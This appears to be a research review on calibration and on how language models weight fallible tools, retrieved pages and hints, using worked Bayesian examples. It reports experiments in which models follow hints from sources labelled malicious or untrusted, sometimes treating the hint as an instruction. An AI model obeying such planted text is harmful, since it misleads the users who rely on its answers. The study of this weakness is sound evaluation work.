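# Do well-calibrated language models correctly weight unreliable tools and retrieved evidence?

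## Calibration, tools and retrieved evidence

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and choosing one. Training on large amounts of text lets it answer many factual questions unaided. Increasingly, models also use outside help, such as a search engine, a calculator, a document the user pastes in, or another model's output. Any of these can be wrong. Researchers have known for some years how to check whether a model's confidence in its own answers is accurate. They have only recently begun to test directly the separate question of whether a model that passes this check also gives outside help appropriate weight.

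### Calibration and its measures

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast gave a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, 70% of the answers a language model gives with 70% confidence should be right, and the same should hold at every other confidence level. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a population of answers and is separate from accuracy. A model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

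The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by how many answers it holds:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the m-th bin and n the total number of answers. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through a toy case in which a classifier labels nine inputs as cat, dog or toad. With five equal bins the sum looks like this:

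| Bin | Confidences in it | Right | Average confidence | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | none | – | – | – | 0 |
| 0.2–0.4 | none | – | – | – | 0 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.51, 0.58 | 1 of 2 | 0.545 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.63, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78 | 3 of 4 | 0.688 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.83, 0.85, 0.92 | 2 of 3 | 0.867 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

The last column adds up to about 0.104, so confidence and accuracy differ by roughly ten percentage points on average. Most of that difference comes from the top bin, where the classifier is overconfident.

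ECE has well-known weaknesses. Its value depends on how the predictions are binned. With ten bins instead of five, the same nine predictions give an ECE of about 0.18 (putting the 0.70 in the lower of its two possible bins). A model can also have an ECE of 0 without discriminating between inputs at all. Pavlovic gives the example of a classifier that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 when seven of ten inputs are cats.

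Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, which is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The nine predictions above have a Brier score of 0.22, and the one wrong answer given at 0.92 accounts for more than two fifths of the total. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score only by reporting the true probability. A third measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC measures only ranking, so adding ten points to every confidence would not change it.

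*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 four-way multiple-choice questions, with an answer and a probability required for each. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of one human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 did worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367. Newer models have since replaced these, and the questions were unusual (such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel), so the ranking matters less than the spread. Good calibration is limited to some models and some kinds of question. Calibration figures are also hard to find; Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public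 reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

All of these measures need a confidence for each answer, and there is more than one place to get it.

One measure of a model's confidence comes from its token probabilities. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Longer answers tend to have smaller products because more probabilities are multiplied, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6. Both calculations require access to the token probabilities, which companies often do not provide.

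Another measure of confidence is agreement between repeated answers. The experimenter asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the model gives the same answer. The intuition in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) is that a confident model should give stable answers. However, a model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

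Verbalized confidence is the probability that a model states in its reply when asked, such as "80%". It works with any model, and it is the only one of these signals that an ordinary user sees. Some methods combine verbalized confidence with token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that reads the probabilities a model gives to each digit when it is about to write its confidence, and takes the expected value.

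These readings can disagree about the same answer, and the disagreement depends partly on how they are measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) fixed the answers of five small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) and changed only the text placed before the answer when reading its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the change of context affected how the scores ranked the answers as well as the size of the scores. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change reversed which signal, token or verbalized, had the lower ECE. A claim that a model is well calibrated therefore means little unless we know which confidence signal the experimenters measured and after what prompt.

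### Search, retrieval and agents

Suppose a user asks in what year a certain bridge opened, and the model has a search tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of documentation for developers, lays out the loop that follows, which goes roughly like this:

1. The application sends the model the question together with a description of each available tool and the inputs it takes.
2. The model writes a structured request, in this case the name of the search tool and a query about the bridge.
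3. Ordinary code outside the model runs the search.
4. The code puts the results back into the conversation as text.
5. The model continues from everything now in front of it. It either makes another request, which starts the loop again, or writes its answer.

In this literature, an agent is a model running in such a loop. The fourth step is the important one for trust, because the search result reaches the model as more text to condition on. According to Anthropic's page, the model never receives the code behind a developer's own tool, only the developer's description and the result. So if the model estimates the tool's reliability at all, it has to rely on that description, the look and content of the result, or what it learned in training about similar tools and sources.

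Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is an older and simpler arrangement. A designer splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, a search component called the retriever scores the passages against it and adds the best matches to the model's prompt alongside the question. The model then answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a RAG pipeline from an agent by who controls the sequence of steps. The designer of a pipeline fixes the sequence in advance, even if it includes several rounds of retrieval, whereas an agent chooses during the run whether to retrieve, what to look for and when to stop.

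RAG pipelines and agents can go wrong in different ways. A RAG pipeline may give the model a passage on a question it could have answered correctly without one. An agent has usually requested its evidence with a query it wrote itself, and it can search again if the result looks odd. In both cases, though, the model has a text that may be false and an answer it would have given without that text.

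### The question

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) also treats external evidence as arriving when the model already has a distribution over possible answers. In the bridge example, suppose that without a search (closed-book) the model would answer 1932 with 70% confidence, with 1923 as the only alternative. The search returns a page that gives 1923. If pages of this kind are right 60% of the time, and there is no other evidence, Bayes' rule keeps the answer at 1932 and lowers the confidence to about 61%. If they are right 90% of the time, the same closed-book answer and the same page should lead the model to switch to 1923, with about 79% confidence.

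A standard calibration test on question answering holds the input fixed, collects a model's answers and confidences, and compares them with the truth. It does not test whether the model weights new evidence correctly, which requires changing both its answer and its confidence by the right amount when a fallible source supplies something new. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) make a closely related distinction in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*. They define calibration in the usual way and add a requirement of "evidence sensitivity", which is that when the evidence changes, the model's confidence should rise or fall by as much as its chance of being right. They also prove that calibration does not guarantee evidence sensitivity. Their experiments varied how complete the evidence was, by withholding test results from a medical case or supporting paragraphs from a question. When a source may be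 wrong, the model must also allow for the possibility that the new text is misleading.

Part of the literature on agents uses "calibration" in a different sense. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025), for example, calls an agent well calibrated if it answers only once it has retrieved clear and sufficient evidence. An agent could meet this standard for when to stop searching and still state very inaccurate confidences.

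Models should still defer to tools sometimes, because tools can supply information the models lack. Kawada and Kellis point out that a model that always defers inherits every error of its source, while one that never defers gives up the gains. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models describe 500 entities taken from real chat logs, once without web search and once with a compulsory search, and scored the descriptions for factual accuracy. Search raised the average score of all seven models. Gemma3-27B went from 0.60 to 0.80 and GPT-OSS-120B from 0.61 to 0.76, while GPT-5.5, which already scored 0.85 without search, gained only 0.01.

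The compulsory search made some descriptions worse, which the averages don't show. Among the 150 entities that GPT-OSS-120B had described with high accuracy unaided, search made 32% of the descriptions worse, while it improved 44% among the other 350. For GPT-5.5, taking the better of the two descriptions for each entity would have given 0.94. That is an upper bound that relies on hindsight, and some of the gap is probably chance variation between two attempts, but it leaves a fair amount of room for choosing better between them.

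### Why one might expect calibration to help, and why not

Intuitively, good calibration should help a model decide when to defer. A calibrated model is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, so it should be very reluctant to change such an answer when a web page contradicts it. If its confidence is 30%, it should readily accept the page's answer. *SMART* (2025), which trains agents to avoid needless tool calls, appeals to the psychology of metacognition, which holds that people use their awareness of the limits of their knowledge to decide how to approach a problem. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier work on tool use. It treats tool use as partly a calibration problem, in which a model should answer alone when it knows the answer and use a tool when it doesn't. Calibration also matters statistically, because the 70% in the bridge example was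 one of the two numbers the calculation needed, and a badly calibrated model would have started from a wrong value.

A closed-book test does not measure the other number, the reliability of the page. According to *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of how systems use uncertainty estimates, most approaches to tool use rely on uncertainty to decide whether to call a tool but do not deal with errors in what the tool returns. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, argue that methods built for single answers miss the uncertainty that tools introduce and the way an early mistake can spoil every later step while the agent stays confident. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, applied three families of these single-answer methods to tool-using agents, on five models and four datasets, and found the transfer often useful but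 uneven.

Kim and Kang found that rewording an instruction, without adding any evidence about the answer, could move a token score from 0.149 to 0.732. A retrieved page is therefore unlikely to always move the score by the amount its evidence warrants. They also asked their small models to rate answers from elsewhere. The models' stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it was skewed towards their own mistakes. Rating a supplied answer is close to what a model has to do with a search result.

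Wu and colleagues found a similar split using small classifiers that read models' internal activations. The classifiers could predict fairly well whether a model needed help, which depends only on the model and the task. For most models, these predictions were better than the model's own report. The same kind of classifier could not reliably predict whether a tool call would help, which also depends on what the tool returns and what the model does with it.

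## Why calibration does not guarantee correct weighting

### Bayes' rule for a fallible source

Take a multiple-choice question with four options and a tool that returns one of them. The tool is right with probability r, and when it is wrong it picks evenly among the three wrong options. Suppose it returns B. If B is the correct answer, the probability of that result was r. If the correct answer is A, the probability was (1 − r)/3, because B is then one of three equally likely mistakes, and the same goes for C and D. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each option by the probability of the observed result under that option. B therefore gains on each of its rivals by a factor of

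r ÷ ((1 − r)/3) = 3r/(1 − r)

An answer with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. The tool's result multiplies the odds of B by the factor above, so the log-odds of B change by log(3r/(1 − r)). Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* as their benchmark for how far a hint should move a model. The change depends only on r, so it is the same whatever probability the model gave B beforehand. The probabilities of the other three options keep the same ratios to one another.

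At r = 25% the factor is 1 and the move is zero, because a tool that is only as accurate as a random guess provides no information. Below 25% the move is negative, so the tool's choice of B is evidence against B.

Now suppose that the model's closed-book probabilities are 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 each for C and D, and the tool returns B:

| Tool's reliability r | Factor 3r/(1 − r) | Change in log-odds of B | A | B | C and D, each |
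|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 | −1.10 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1.95 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 27 | 3.30 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.02 |

The model should switch to B if the tool is right 70% of the time, but keep A, with less confidence than before, if the tool is right 40% of the time. The two answers tie at r = 0.5 because A was initially three times as probable as B, and the factor at that reliability is exactly 3. A model that began with 0.9 on A and 0.04 on B should switch only if the tool's reliability is above about 0.88.

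Real sources seldom spread their mistakes evenly. Kawada and Kellis give the more general rule, in which the log-odds of B against A move by

log(r/(1 − r)) − log ν

where ν is the probability that the tool, if it errs on a question whose answer is A, errs by returning B. With three equally likely mistakes ν is 1/3, which gives back the formula above. But suppose that B is the only mistake this tool ever makes when the answer is A. This could happen with an out-of-date database, if A is the current holder of an office and B the previous one. Then ν is 1, and at r = 0.7 the factor between B and A falls from 7 to about 2.3. If the tool's mistakes are still even when the answer is C or D, A ends up with 0.53 and B with 0.41, so the model should keep its answer. The tool is as reliable as before, yet the correct response is the opposite one. A single trust score for a source is enough only when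 its errors fall evenly.

### Calibrated models that use a tool badly

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still fall well short of this benchmark. Suppose a model faces a large set of four-option questions. It knows half of them, on which its closed-book answers are right 95% of the time, and it guesses on the rest, with 25% right. It has a tool that is right 70% of the time on both halves, independently of the model, and both spread their mistakes evenly. Here are four ways in which the model could answer:

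| Policy | Confidence, known half | Confidence, other half | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the tool | 95% | 25% | 60% | 0.118 |
| Always copy the tool | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Keep own answer on the known half, copy the tool elsewhere | 95% | 70% | 82.5% | 0.129 |
| Same answers, with confidence adjusted for agreement | 99% if the tool agrees, 86% if not | 70% | 82.5% | 0.127 |

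All four policies have an expected calibration error of zero, so a test of calibration alone could not tell them apart. The second and third use the same tool but differ by 12.5 percentage points in accuracy. Only the fourth follows Bayes' rule completely. On the known half, it changes the confidence but never the answer, because a tool with 70% accuracy can't overturn an answer held with 95% confidence.

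The Brier score does not rank them properly either when it covers only the confidence in the chosen answer. The model that ignores the tool gets the best score despite having the lowest accuracy, because a calibrated confidence of 25% gives a lower average score (0.188) than a calibrated confidence of 70% (0.210). A fuller version of the Brier score, which sums the squared errors over all four options, gives about 0.29 for both the third and fourth policies, compared with 0.42 for ignoring the tool and 0.48 for always copying it.

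When a model copies the tool's answer and states 70% confidence, that figure is correct overall but badly wrong for half of the questions. On the known half, the tool agrees with the model 67% of the time. The copied answer is right in 99% of cases when they agree and in only 11% when they disagree. On the other half, the copied answer is right 70% of the time. Weighted by how often each case occurs, these rates average exactly 70%.

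Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this kind of error, called grouping loss. In their example, a classifier assigns a 60% probability of cancer to a group of people, of whom 60% do have cancer. The group could still contain one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which 20% do. The expected Brier score is the sum of calibration loss, grouping loss and an irreducible part that remains even when every probability is as good as the available information allows. For the copying policy above, calibration loss is 0, grouping loss is 0.087 and the irreducible part is 0.123, for a total of 0.210. Expected calibration error measures only calibration loss. *Beyond calibration* also lists examples from the research literature of confusing a calibrated classifier's confidence with the true probability for an individual case.

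### When the evidence changes

Li and colleagues derive a similar split for a model whose evidence varies. They take one question and pair it with several different sets of evidence, which they call evidence states. In state s the model has some probability pₛ of answering correctly, and it gives a confidence cₛ before it answers. For two states s and t of the same question, let

δₛₜ = (cₜ − cₛ) − (pₜ − pₛ)

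This is zero when the confidence changes by exactly as much as the chance of success. If a question has m evidence states, and c̄ and p̄ are the averages of c and p over them, then

average of (c − p)² = average of (c̄ − p̄)² + average of (1/2m²) Σ δₛₜ²

The average on the left is over all states of all questions. The averages on the right are over questions, each weighted by its number of states, and the sum is over all ordered pairs of states. The first term measures the error in estimating a question's average success, and the second measures the error in how confidence changes with the evidence.

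The proof uses the error in each state, eₛ = cₛ − pₛ. For any set of numbers, the average square equals the square of the average plus the variance. The square of the average error is the first term. The variance equals half the average squared difference between pairs, and eₜ − eₛ = δₛₜ, so the variance is the second term.

The formula can be applied to a medical case from the same paper, in which a two-day-old boy is vomiting bile and has a swollen abdomen. The correct diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. The answering model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and its success rate in each state comes from ten sampled answers. Its confidence is the probability it assigned to answering now rather than seeking more information.

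| Evidence supplied | Success rate | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| History and physical examination | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average squared error is 0.255, with 0.151 from the first term and 0.104 from the second. A model that gives a confidence of 0.60 in all five states would be perfectly calibrated on the case, because the average success rate is also 0.60. Its first term would be zero, but its second would be 0.112, slightly above 0.104. This model would be equally confident with and without the biopsy, even though the biopsy settles the diagnosis.

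Calibration thus does not constrain the second term. Li and colleagues describe it as constraining the first, but it does so only loosely. Suppose a model succeeds on average 90% of the time on one question and 30% on another, and gives 60% confidence on both. If each question contributes the same number of states, the model is calibrated, yet the first term is 0.09. Li and colleagues then train models to reduce both terms, using a method called SuffiCE.

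The algebra also holds when the evidence may be false, so it applies to tools. A model might copy the answers of two tools, one right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and report 70% confidence after either. If it used each tool equally often, it would be calibrated, although its chance of being right differs by 40 percentage points between the two. However, the decomposition takes the model's way of answering as fixed and measures only whether its confidence tracks the success of the resulting answers. A model that copied tools far too readily could in principle track its own success perfectly, making both terms zero, but correct weighting also requires the model to choose the right answer.

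### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration is one way to narrow the gap. It requires confidence to match accuracy within each of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) motivates this requirement with questions about the capitals of US states and questions about citations for theorems in functional analysis. A model could be calibrated overall but systematically underconfident about the capitals and overconfident about the citations, as long as the errors cancelled.

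Whether a predictor appears calibrated depends on how the answers are grouped. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) started with a predictor of whether answers by Qwen3-8B, another small open model, were correct. They had already calibrated it within each topic. On computer-security questions that received 70–80% confidence, its average confidence was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible options, only 50.0% of these answers were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest, at almost the same average confidence. Adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5–15.0% on four question sets, compared with calibration by topic alone. They also prove that extra groups can help only if they carry information about the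 predictor's errors that the existing groups lack.

For a model with a tool, the natural groups are combinations of the model's closed-book confidence, the identity of the source and whether the model's closed-book answer matches the source's. To be calibrated within these groups, the copying policy in the earlier example would have to replace its uniform 70% with 99%, 70% and 11%, and the 11% would be a clear reason not to copy. If the model had calibrated probabilities for all four options within each group, picking the most probable option would give the best accuracy possible from the information that defines the groups.

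Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reach a similar conclusion about people who take advice from a classifier. A person decides whether the answer to a question is yes, using her own confidence that it is and the classifier's. They prove that in some cases, even with a perfectly calibrated classifier, the best possible decision rule makes her less inclined to decide yes when her own confidence or the classifier's is higher, which seems irrational.

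For example, suppose the classifier reports 40% and 60% equally often, and at each value the person's own confidence is low in half the cases and high in the other half. When the person's confidence is low, the answer is yes in 55% of the cases that received 40% and in 45% of those that received 60%. When it is high, the figures are 25% and 75%. Averaged over both confidence levels, the classifier is perfectly calibrated. But a person with low confidence who wants to be right as often as possible should say yes at 40% and no at 60%, which few people would think to do. Calibrating the classifier separately at each level of the person's confidence removes the problem. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested such an adjustment in a card-guessing game, and it cut the average mismatch between the AI's confidence and the players' by a third, and the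 largest mismatch by almost half. A language model that receives a tool's result is in the same position as the person in the example. The tool's published accuracy, like the classifier's calibration, is an average, taken over all the models and questions the tool has been used for.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for repeated exchanges, in which two parties take turns stating a prediction. A party is "conversation calibrated" if its predictions are right on average given both its own current prediction and the other party's last one. This condition is weaker than full Bayesian reasoning, and any Bayesian with a correct prior meets it. If both parties meet it over a long series of cases, then in all but a fraction δ of the cases they come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, and their final predictions have a lower squared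 error than either party's initial ones. For ε = δ = 0.1 the bound is 1,000 rounds, so the guarantee is more theoretical than practical.

All of these conditions need data. Combining five levels of closed-book confidence, ten sources, and agreement or disagreement gives 100 groups, and each group needs enough questions with known answers. A source that is new to the model belongs to none of these groups, so the model has to estimate both r and the kinds of questions the source gets wrong from other information, such as a description or a track record.

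Averaging two calibrated forecasts can give the wrong probability, as a weather example in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) shows. A season is divided into three equal parts. One calibrated forecaster gives a 1/3 chance of rain in the first two parts and 2/3 in the last. Another gives 2/3 in the first part and 1/3 in the other two. Because the first forecaster is calibrated, it must rain on 2/3 of the days in the last part. Because the second is calibrated, the same is true of the first part. Each forecaster's 1/3 must also be correct on average over two parts, so it never rains in the middle one. Both forecasters give 1/3 on those days, so their average is also 1/3, but the correct probability is zero. Calibration determines the correct probabilities in this example only because of the particular numbers chosen. In general, many different combined probabilities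 are consistent with the same calibrated forecasts, and a decision-maker who knows how the forecasters get their information can do strictly better than one who knows only that they are calibrated.

Which questions the tool gets wrong matters just as much in the example with the two halves. Suppose the tool is still right 70% of the time overall, but 45% of the time on the questions the model knows and 95% of the time on the others. If the model keeps its own answers on the known half and copies the tool on the other half, its accuracy is 95%. If the tool's two figures are reversed, the same policy gives 70%, the same as copying the tool on every question. Kawada and Kellis prove a related result, that how reliable a source must be to be worth consulting depends on the model's own competence.

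### What calibration still contributes

A well-calibrated closed-book answer still supplies a good prior for Bayes' rule. With only two possible answers, a model contradicted by a source should switch if and only if the source's reliability r is greater than the model's prior confidence p. Yang and Yeung (2026) use this rule as their benchmark in *Resist, Update, Reject*. In the bridge example, the threshold is 70%.

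An error in p therefore leads to wrong decisions. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right only 60% of the time, and an independent source with r = 0.8 contradicts one of them. The model uses the correct r and applies the rule correctly, but it compares 0.8 with 0.9 and keeps its answer. The source is right in about 73% of such disagreements. Better calibration would fix this mistake without changing how the model treats sources.

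According to *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024), someone who sees only a calibrated prediction can treat it as the true probability and do as well, on average, as that prediction allows. This holds however serious each possible mistake would be. But it doesn't guarantee that the model used its evidence well in reaching the prediction.

A good prior must also distinguish between questions. In the earlier example, accuracy rose from 70% to 82.5% because the model's closed-book confidence was 95% on some questions and 25% on others, so it could rely on its own answers where they were likely to be right. A model that reported 60% closed-book confidence on every question would also be calibrated, but under Bayes' rule it would copy the tool every time, and its accuracy would be 70%. For this purpose, AUROC is at least as relevant as calibration error.

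Some experimental evidence suggests that better beliefs improve a model's choices but are not enough to make them correct. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines two versions of Gemma-2 9B, a small open model, on a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred, so it can infer what the user cares about. An earlier team had trained one version on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other on the users' true choices. The first agreed with the ideal assistant in 84% of cases and the second in 69%. Transferring the first version's internal beliefs about the user into the second raised the second's agreement, but not to the first's level. This result bears on the question only indirectly,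 because the evidence in the task was the users' own choices and not the output of a faulty tool.

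## Experiments that state how reliable a source is

The most direct way to test how a model weights evidence is to tell it how often a source is right, then compare the change in its answers with the change that Bayes' rule requires. Guo and colleagues ran such a test on MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions, with small open models that reason in writing before they answer. They first gave the models hints without saying how accurate the hints were.

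### Hints from a professor, a friend and a dog

The experiment used 800 questions for each of three models (Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B), with one option per question chosen regardless of whether it was right. The model's closed-book probabilities for these options ranged fairly evenly from 0 to 1. A hint was then added to the question, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", or the same sentence with "my friend" or "my dog" in place of the professor. Qwen and Gemma answered each question 500 times without a hint and 500 times with each hint, and SmolLM3 answered 200 times. An option's probability is the share of these samples in which the model chose it.

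On average, a hint added about the same amount to the log-odds of the option it named, whatever that option's probability had been. For options with a closed-book probability between 10% and 90%, a line was fitted relating the log-odds with the hint to the log-odds without it. A slope of 1 would mean a constant shift. The slopes ranged from 0.92 to 1.09 across the nine combinations of model and source. The probabilities of the other three options also kept roughly the same ratios to one another. So the models' answers changed in the form that Bayes' rule prescribes for a source that, when wrong, is equally likely to name any of the wrong options.

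The size of the change is harder to justify. The dog's hint shifted the log-odds by 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, and the professor's hint shifted them by 3.86 and 3.42. The friend's hint had almost the same effect as the dog's. A shift of 2.40 multiplies the odds by 11, which raises an option's probability from 20% to about 73%. Under Bayes' rule, that shift would be correct for a source that answers 79% of four-option exam questions correctly.

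The effect of a hint varied a lot from question to question around these averages, but the pattern was similar for every source. The correlation between the dog's effect and the friend's was 0.86 in Qwen, 0.89 in Gemma and 0.78 in SmolLM3. The researchers could therefore use the effects of two sources on a given answer to predict how far a hint from the third would move it.

### Nine stated accuracies

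The second experiment used 200 questions each for Qwen and Gemma. The prompt gave an independent predictor's choice and its accuracy, r, and stated that its mistakes were spread evenly across the three wrong options. Under these conditions, the log-odds of the predictor's choice should shift by exactly log(3r/(1 − r)). The "equivalent" columns below give the accuracy that would have justified each average shift.

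| Stated accuracy | Required shift | Qwen's shift | Equivalent accuracy | Gemma's shift | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 71% | 1.72 | 65% |
| 1% | −3.50 | 2.83 | 85% | 1.68 | 64% |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 81% | 1.52 | 60% |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 83% | 1.59 | 62% |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 86% | 1.61 | 63% |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 90% | 1.68 | 64% |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 95% | 1.91 | 69% |
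| 99% | 5.69 | 4.31 | 96% | 1.95 | 70% |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.41 | 96% | 2.10 | 73% |

The required shift rises by 5.89 as the stated accuracy goes from 5% to 95%, but Qwen's shift rose by only 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. Both models also moved towards the predictor's choice when its stated accuracy was at or below chance. An option chosen by a predictor with 0% accuracy must be wrong, but Qwen chose it in 79% of its answers and Gemma in 73%, up from 49% for both without the hint.

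Gemma responded to all nine predictors roughly as if they were right 60–73% of the time, so it gave poor sources too much weight and very good ones too little. At 95% reliability, Qwen shifted by almost exactly the right amount, so an experiment that used only highly reliable sources would have wrongly suggested that Qwen follows Bayes' rule well.

A model that ignored the stated reliability of a predictor and used its own guess instead would produce a nearly flat column like Gemma's. This could be reasonable if the prompt might be exaggerating the predictor's reliability, but it makes less sense when the prompt says the source is useless. Even where distrust is reasonable, a model that ignores accurate information about its sources can't weight them correctly.

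These failures have little to do with closed-book calibration, because the required shift does not depend on the prior.

### Malicious sources and explicit warnings

Both models could move away from an option when the professor's hint was "the answer is not (X)". The log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and by 1.5 in Gemma. A stated accuracy below 25% is also evidence against the named option, but the models had to infer this, and they mostly failed to do so.

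Guo and colleagues then attributed the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The average shift was still slightly positive, at 0.44 in both models, although such a hint should presumably have no effect or count against the option. Responses differed widely between questions. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes rejected the suggestion because of the stated intent and sometimes treated it as an instruction.

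A further condition comes closer to retrieval. The researchers placed the professor's or dog's hint inside a mock excerpt from an external question-and-answer page. They then added a sentence before it which said that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer. These are the average shifts on 200 questions per model, nearly all with a wrong option as the hint:

| Model and source | Hint alone | Hint in a retrieved excerpt | Excerpt with a warning |
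|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, professor | 3.68 | 3.67 | 1.71 |
| Qwen, dog | 2.23 | 2.01 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, professor | 3.03 | 3.60 | 2.06 |
| Gemma, dog | 1.91 | 3.18 | 1.63 |

The warning roughly halved the effect, although full compliance with the warning would have eliminated it. The dog's opinion influenced Gemma considerably more when it appeared on a retrieved page.

### A possible cause in training

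Guo and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded the models for following hints. Developers commonly fine-tune a model by rewarding some outputs while penalizing it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If the reward for choosing a hinted option is R and the weight of the penalty is β, the best policy adds R/β to the log-odds of that option and leaves the ratios between the other options' probabilities unchanged. The increase is the same whether the hint comes from a professor or a dog, because the reward depends only on whether the model followed the hint.

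This does not yet explain the measurements. R/β compares the model before and after training on the same hinted prompt, whereas the experiments compare the trained model with a hint and without one. The link between the two is

measured shift = A + B − C

where A is the effect the hint already had before training, B is the change that training makes to the hinted answer, and C is the change it makes, as a side effect, to the answer without a hint.

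They had no access to the models' training histories, so they tested the idea on a small transformer trained from scratch. They trained it on 800 artificial questions, each with known probabilities for four answers, and on hints from two sources. One source carried no information, so the correct shift was 0, and the other was right about 47.5% of the time, which made the correct shift 1. After the transformer learned to respond correctly to both, they rewarded it equally for following either, with R = 1 and β = 0.6. After 5,000 updates, hints from the uninformative source produced a substantial positive shift. The informative source still had a larger effect, and both shifts were roughly constant over the middle range of probabilities, as in the language models.

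The transformer's answers to prompts without hints also drifted, although this stage of training included no such prompts. The drift varied by question and was the main reason the same questions were susceptible to both sources. An undiscriminating reward is therefore enough to produce the observed pattern, but whether it did so in Qwen and Gemma is unknown. The researchers chose which stage of the transformer's training to analyse because its curves resembled those of the language models.

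### Stated reliability in larger models

Guo and colleagues used only small models because they needed hundreds of reasoned answers per question. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested four larger models with a measure that needed less computation. They took 5,000 exam questions in English and four Indian languages, and added a sentence saying that a source that is right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that changed to this wrong option, with extended reasoning switched off where possible.

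| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable | "A subject expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
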